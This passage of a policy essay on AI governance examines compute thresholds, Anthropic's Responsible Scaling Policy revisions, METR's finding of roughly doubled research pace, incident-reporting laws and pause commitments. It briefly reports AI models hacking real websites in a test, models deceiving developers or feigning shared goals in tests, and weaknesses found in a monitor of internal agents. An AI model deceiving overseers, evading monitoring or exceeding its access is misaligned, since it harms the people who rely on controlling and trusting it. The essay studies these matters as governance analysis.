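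A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But a model could then escape regulation without being any safer, because at the same growth rates, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold in 15 to 20 months. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and *Over eight months of progress in two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

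A relative threshold suits duties meant for the leading developer, such as looking for new dangers. A fixed threshold is better for a known danger, because the danger remains when a rival trains a larger model.

### The same ability for less compute

Compute thresholds weaken as training methods improve. Developers describe the combined effect of compute and better methods as effective compute, the amount of computation that would have given the same result with older methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold.

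At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. An ability that first requires 10^26 operations would require less than 10^25 after 25 months, and a model with that ability could then fall below even the EU's threshold.

If AI doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year instead of two. If training compute still grew only threefold a year, methods would have to improve 27-fold, and the same tenfold drop in required compute would take about eight months. Compute thresholds would therefore weaken fastest during an acceleration driven by AI research, when regulators would need them most.

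The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer can run a model for longer, or run many copies at once, without adding to its training total. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. A developer near a threshold could legally, and without falsifying anything, shift spending from training to use and get more from a model that stays below the threshold.

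### New tests after a set amount of growth

Companies have also used effective compute to decide when to repeat their tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests after a twofold increase. Anthropic's first policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a sixfold one. The table shows how often these tests would be due in Anthropic's illustration, at the normal pace and at twice that pace.

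| Increase before new tests | Company | Interval at normal pace | Interval at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | Anthropic | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | Google DeepMind | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

If a rule requires tests after a fixed amount of progress, the tests become more frequent when progress speeds up, so nobody has to predict the pace. With a yearly review, more progress would happen between tests. But the company has to estimate how much its own methods have improved, and outsiders can't check that estimate the way they could check a count of computing operations.

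Testers also have to be able to keep up with the required tests. Anthropic's rule also required new tests once a model had received three months of improvements after its main training. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods.

Anthropic's current policy relies on regular Risk Reports and the company's judgment. The company must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not set a ratio for what counts as significant.

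### A threshold for the speed of progress

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, a company crosses the threshold for automated research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which depends on how fast models are improving.

Anthropic considers acceleration dramatic if it observes or expects progress over a year to be twice as fast as both the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research and the rate the company would otherwise expect. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

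Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." The July revision excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI but stays constant with it, AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate.

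A trigger based on the speed of progress is attractive because nobody has to name the dangerous ability in advance. Faster general progress is likely to bring most dangerous abilities closer, including ones that no test covers. The trigger is also a way to check the assumption behind every safety margin that the pace of progress will stay the same.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail how a METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, ending on October 29, 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

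The main evidence METR was able to publish comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but the result depends on how the analysis is done.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
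| Anthropic's index, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95 percent interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range in the second row comes from varying the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

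Including unreleased models made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz explains that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to sustain, but a jump could still account for part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a faster trend, and found that a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. This is an informal reanalysis on a web forum, but it shows that the same scores can support an estimate well short of a doubling.

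METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The strongest evidence is not public. METR could disclose its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of how quickly methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgment on trust, though METR has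 less reason than Anthropic to give a biased answer.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

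METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported on November 6. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it alongside the policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

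The recent rate of progress is too close to double the earlier rate to tell whether the company has reached a doubling. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year and a doubling would be 30.5. The difference of 1.5 points is the same size as the lead that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 had on the index in August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An unusually high or low score for one model could therefore change the answer.

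METR's baseline may also be lower than the policy's. METR used the average rate over 19 months, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch, progress since October 2025 would be less than 1.9 times the policy's baseline.

However, under the policy it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling and for automation to be plausibly responsible. On that basis, Cotra's reading is reasonable whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

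The claim that progress will probably accelerate further is a forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if more research labor has already roughly doubled the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments can't limit progress as severely as some economists had expected. But Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. Some of the recent speedup also came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which may not continue.

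### What follows from crossing it

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop training models when the company crosses the threshold. For this level of automation, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep complete logs of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for signs of sabotage or other misconduct. Finally, it plans to check its models' behavior systematically and to have in-house testers find more ways around its safeguards than outsiders find through its public reward program.

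A Risk Report that covers such models must also undergo outside review if its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. At least one independent reviewer must see each section, with redactions only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticize the company but can't reveal confidential information, so the public could still get conclusions it can't check.

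Anthropic promises to delay development only in two competitive situations. If it has a clear lead, with no rival soon able to build a comparable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every rival at this level has contained the risk, Anthropic must do at least as well. If rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, crossing the threshold does not by itself require any delay.

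The policy also says that every frontier developer should be able to show at this point that its security can prevent theft by any state that has not accepted a credible safety regime, and that even its chief executive can't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry in September to slow the pace of improvement.

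### How much warning the speed trigger gives

A change in the pace of progress takes time to detect. On Anthropic's index, doubling the old pace would add about 7.6 points a year more than increasing it to 1.5 times. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a leading model extends about 3 points either side of the estimate. If Anthropic's scores are similarly uncertain, the two trends would take almost five months to differ by more than the error in one score. By then, the company would already have made progress that would have taken up to ten months at the old pace.

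The public has to wait even longer. On November 5, METR published its view that the July 15 models might have crossed the threshold. In the 113 days between those dates, models' time horizon would have doubled at the recent rate of once every 3.6 months. Brinsa adds that a model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders know only about the previous generation.

As late as February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR agreed with that rating but found that the company's report did not adequately support it. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR thinks Anthropic might have crossed the threshold within five months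 of that report. A safeguard that took a year to build would not have been ready by then, even if Anthropic had started it in February.

Forecasters didn't warn of a speedup this large. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's published estimate for the release of Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, was at least 1.5 times.

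More informative measures might give an earlier signal. Model 2's lead on Anthropic's index equaled only about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. Employees' impressions are less useful. In informal polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if experiments are quicker to set up, they may still have to wait for computing power.

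A company can also easily influence the speed trigger. The company chooses the benchmarks, the models to include and the baseline period, and METR's results show that such choices can change the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold, so METR's assessment does not trigger any duty. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result.

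A fairer version would fix the baseline and the method before the results are known and let an outside evaluator decide whether the threshold has been met. It would also add a lower threshold with lighter duties. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. For example, at 1.5 times the baseline pace, a company could have to start the security work that takes longest and give evaluators full access, while the more burdensome duties would apply only once the pace had doubled. The lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but they would be less of a burden on the company.

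### Incidents

Several laws already require developers to report incidents. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

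An incident can trigger a commitment without any forecast of AI progress, and it can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. It can also persuade people who were not convinced by test results. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

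Incident triggers may not take effect until someone has been hurt. Under California law, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The law does provide one kind of early warning by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

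Reporting minor incidents makes an early warning more likely but can't guarantee one. If minor incidents are ten times as frequent as catastrophes, and both occur at random at constant rates, there is a one in eleven chance that a catastrophe comes first. Developers also need time to respond to an incident. If serious incidents of one type happen once a year on average, and a safeguard against them takes a year to build, there is a 63 percent chance of another incident before the safeguard is finished.

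The reporting deadlines also don't start until somebody notices the incident. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records, so a reporting deadline could not have helped before then.

A company that monitors its models less will find fewer incidents, so it may look safer. Even a company that monitors them can miss incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that a three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Companies with a duty to report incidents should therefore also have a duty to look for them, and outsiders should check how well they do so.

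Incidents are most useful for triggering actions that take hours or days. A developer can suspend the agents involved, switch on a safeguard it has already built, warn other companies and search its own records for similar cases. If the only adequate response is a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, the incident has come too late to trigger its development.

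## Whether commitments hold when they fall due

A commitment with a well-chosen trigger and a generous lead time can still fail, because the company that made it can change it. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it in 1977 with a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this build there anyway.

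A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and the company sees a 10 percent chance that it will ever have to pause. On the day it makes the promise, the expected cost is $500 million, and benefits such as easier recruitment start at once. If the condition arises, the cost becomes the full $5 billion, while the company has already enjoyed many of the benefits. Let *C* be the cost of keeping the promise, *R* the cost of breaking or rewriting it, and *H* the value that the company's leaders place on the harm they would prevent. They will keep the promise if

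*R* + *H* > *C*.

Bad forecasts raise *C*, because the pause has to last until the late safeguard is ready.

A company may also revise a rule because it has learned the rule was badly designed. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, but the timing of a change is some evidence. The Federal Reserve dropped its unemployment threshold shortly before unemployment reached it, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply.

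### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is unusually well documented, because the company publishes each version with a log of changes. The first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance organization GovAI.

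Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could approve faster interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures existed, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

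These steps covered only ASL-3. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025, explaining that thresholds don't group naturally into levels. It activated ASL-3 two months later, about when the tests for the next level would have been due. By early 2026, the detailed instructions for pausing therefore applied to safeguards that Anthropic already had. It had made only a general promise about the next level, which would cost much more.

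In an earlier change, in 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six just after finishing a round of tests three days late. The delay made little difference to safety, but the company responded to the missed deadline by changing the rule.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

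| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
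| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, security that would stop states from stealing the weights | Research on such security; the protection itself is a recommendation to the industry |
| Future improvements | Required safeguards for each threshold | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |

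Anthropic dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher when models were getting close to it. On February 10, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Version 3.0, which removed the threshold, took effect two weeks later. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public still got some of what the old duty would have provided.

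Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened its case that others should act. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, with little federal progress on safety. And the requirements at higher levels would be very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

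A collective action argument connects these reasons. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic had foreseen part of the problem in 2023. It expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to build alone, and hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. The original policy therefore contained a forecast about politics. Both Anthropic and "AI 2027" expected governments to react sooner than they did.

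### Honesty or a broken promise

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favorably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used an existing clause to relax its safeguards, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, which they prefer. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force it to pause.

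Their preference for the rewrite depends on the belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought there was a fair chance of a pause would give up more by accepting the rewrite. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but justified a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the release of very capable models.

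Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expects some readers to be upset that Anthropic is no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He replies that the company could always revise the policy and always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. He admits that readers could easily have got a different impression.

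Anthropic's staff helped create that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's memory, but Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the misunderstanding. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic researcher had also presented such policies as a concrete proposal, which pause campaigners lacked. People who accepted the policy as a substitute for a pause have good reason to feel misled, even though the text allowed revision.

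In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The LessWrong copy quotes Yudkowsky as saying he never had the slightest trust in the policy. A reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance, which is a fair question because a forecast can be scored only if it was recorded beforehand.

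Other critics think if-then commitments were the wrong project from the start. They argue that legislators showed little interest in them and that nobody worked out how a capability test could trigger a legal duty. In their view, the effort should have gone into liability for harm, limits on data centers and explaining the danger directly to policymakers. Defenders answer that campaigns to slow AI down have achieved even less, while companies and legislators have adopted the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to them.

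The laws passed so far give each side some support. They require developers to have frameworks, which the first voluntary policies made familiar, but they mostly let the developer decide which abilities trigger which safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive conceded that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", though they had seemed to be all that was possible (Amodei, 2026).

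### Permission to relax if rivals do

Anthropic's policy has always let the company loosen its safeguards because of what others do, but the condition has become easier to meet. Williams and Freund found that the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

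Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards than before and promises to strengthen them, delaying its models if necessary, when it has a clear lead or when all its close rivals have contained the risk. Previously, it started from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. If one competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay its models.

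Both conditions for a delay are hard to establish. The first requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, yet the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have recently been within a few points of each other on Epoch AI's index. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would provide it would be 41 percent. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

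OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar clause with more limits. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. But it must judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If two companies both followed that last rule, the one with weaker safeguards could never use the other to justify weakening them further, so the two couldn't take turns lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule.

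### Legal duties and their penalties

California, New York and the EU have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which carries the fines.

| Rules | Main duty | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
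| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code also write and follow a framework | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

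A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $580 million if a six-week delay cut its sales by a tenth during those weeks. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that, although a prosecutor might find several violations and the publicity would do further damage. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, more than twice what the company would lose by waiting.

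The American laws also let developers rewrite their frameworks. California requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may therefore be able to weaken its framework legally if it does so openly, although ignoring the published version would break the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so the duty to follow a published framework may not cover promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. False statements are riskier, because California forbids developers from making materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk anywhere.

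A company can't escape the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks by rewriting its own policy, and regulators can reject a framework that doesn't fulfill that duty. Only legislators can remove it, though they have loosened the Act before by delaying its high-risk rules.

Congress could also override the state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. Amodei adds that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. That liability would remain even if a company changed its policy, but it usually applies only after the harm has occurred.

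### Reviewers, trustees and investors

Outside reviewers can embarrass a company that gives a weak justification, but under version 3.0 Anthropic itself decided whether a Risk Report needed a review. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees its mission, the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers.

The trust has less power over the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board approves changes and need only consult the trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, whereas version 2.2 promised publication beforehand. Each year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Before July, Anthropic had to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now it need only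 show them to 200 employees. That may protect secrets, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of the reports.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and US law now lets its investors sue over materially false statements. That includes its warning to them that it may soon reach the threshold for automated research. But securities law only requires a company to be truthful about its plans, not to pause, and shareholders could lose money during a long pause.

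### The pause of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay, but reports differ on what it delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes a delayed release and limits on employees' use of the model, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases. The reports may each describe part of a larger set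 of measures. Johnson quotes Amodei mentioning both a halt to general releases until the filters against misuse improve and a limit on internal use of one model.

According to Nolan, Amodei called the decision proactive, not a response to an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. The company accepted a delay without a binding promise, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's side of the dispute. In the inequality, *H* was evidently large enough, or *C* small enough. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening after the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

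A voluntary pause is still hard to plan around, because the company decides how long it lasts and what would end it. Nolan also reports from the announcement that Amodei wants developers to wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try 14 days, which suggests how far it will go alone. The shorter period may simply be a first experiment, but it is also what one would expect if waiting hurts a company much more when its rivals don't wait.

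### Promises a company would have made earlier

Retroactive if-then commitments are a different proposed test of good faith. Developers would ask what they would have promised several years ago, before the conditions were close to being met, and keep those promises now. In 2020, for example, a careful developer might have promised to pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Researchers have since seen models do both in tests.

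This removes the temptation to set a threshold just above the current model. But the promises are imaginary, and anyone who invents them today knows which conditions models have since met. A critic can choose the alarming conditions and leave out those that turned out to be harmless, and a company can do the reverse. Neither can prove what a developer would have written in 2020.

Old versions of real policies avoid this problem. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration as a year in which effective compute grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that this would be roughly a thousandfold increase. METR found that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, which suggests that the company may be near that threshold too, though METR used a later baseline and a different measure. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the old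 policy would have required security against theft by states, unless the company used its clause about rivals. The current policy requires research toward that level of security.

Anthropic could include this comparison in each Risk Report, stating which thresholds its models would have crossed under earlier versions and which safeguards would now be due. This would not make the old promises binding again, but readers could see what each revision had spared the company from doing and whether the new measures offered comparable protection.

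### Which promises were harder to revise

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in the rewrite. It had already specified them in detail and built them, so keeping the promise no longer required a large new sacrifice. The next level was easier to give up because Anthropic had never fully specified it. But even a detailed rule could change, as when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before the standard applied.

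Public goals with dates have also been met so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and the company itself judged the result.

The change log and published reasons made revisions visible but didn't prevent any. The strongest obstacle to revision is a duty that the company can't alter, backed by a penalty larger than the cost of compliance. Among the rules compared here, only the AI Act comes close to that. An outside body that could veto weaker safeguards in a company's own policy would have a similar effect, but Anthropic's trust has no such veto.

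A more modest step would be to require six months' public notice before a weaker rule takes effect, while letting stricter rules apply at once. At the recent pace, models' time horizon more than triples in six months, so a company that wanted to relax a rule before its models reached the threshold would have to announce the change while they were still well short of it. Employees, regulators and rivals could then object before the change took effect.

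## A combined plan tested against different futures

Dates, indicators and capability thresholds fail in different circumstances, so a plan can use each where it works best. In the plan tested here, a developer first builds the safeguards that would be useful under any forecast. It reviews its risks on fixed dates, however slow progress seems. It starts building a costly new safeguard when an indicator, such as the time horizon of its best model, reaches a set level, and it uses a capability threshold to decide whether it may release a particular model. If a measurement fails or gives an unclear result, the developer acts as though the model had reached the relevant level or threshold. If two parts of the plan require different actions, the developer follows the stricter one.

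### Who does what

| Part of the plan | A developer alone | A government |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards useful on any forecast | Secures its weights, logs its research and keeps a core team ready for the next safeguard | Pays for disease surveillance, stockpiles and repairs to widely used software |
| Dated reviews | Publishes a risk report every six months and re-estimates the doubling time | Fines companies for missing reports and checks each year which companies the law should cover |
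| Indicator triggers | Starts building when its best model reaches the trigger | Fixes the measure and the baseline, and collects comparable figures from every company |
| Capability thresholds | Tests each model and holds back any that lacks its safeguards | Holds rivals to the same threshold and can block a release |
| Caution when measurement fails | Treats an unclear result as a crossing | Puts the burden of proof on the developer by law |

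The government's part of the plan matters most for releases, because a developer that holds back a model on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes letting a US agency fine developers or bar them from releasing further models. One option in the framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. This limit would protect companies from arbitrary enforcement, but an unclear test result isn't on the list, so the agency couldn't enforce the default of caution.

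Governments also need somebody to do the measuring. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening an existing federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Safeguards worth having on any forecast

Some measures are useful whether AI advances quickly, slowly or by an unforeseen method. Sarma and colleagues include government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, because none of these depends on a particular technology. But they warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. A stricter test is whether the measure would still be worth taking if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

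Only some of the measures in Anthropic's framework pass this test. Stockpiling respirators, monitoring for unknown pathogens and replacing obsolete software in power and water systems would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers. Building the capacity to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each within a week, may still be a good idea, but it would be fully useful only if AI keeps finding flaws faster.

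People with very different forecasts already agree on part of the list. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) supports transparency from developers, independent audits and government capacity to track AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate later. They expect this to cost taxpayers money but barely burden companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish how far they have automated AI research, which would be particularly cheap.

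Developers can prepare too. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and studied which systems would take longest to change. It had mostly tested how much such security would reduce productivity, and had not focused on the physical protection that would go with it. In May, the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Preparation like this shortens the lead time, but developers still have to put the safeguard in place.

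### Four futures

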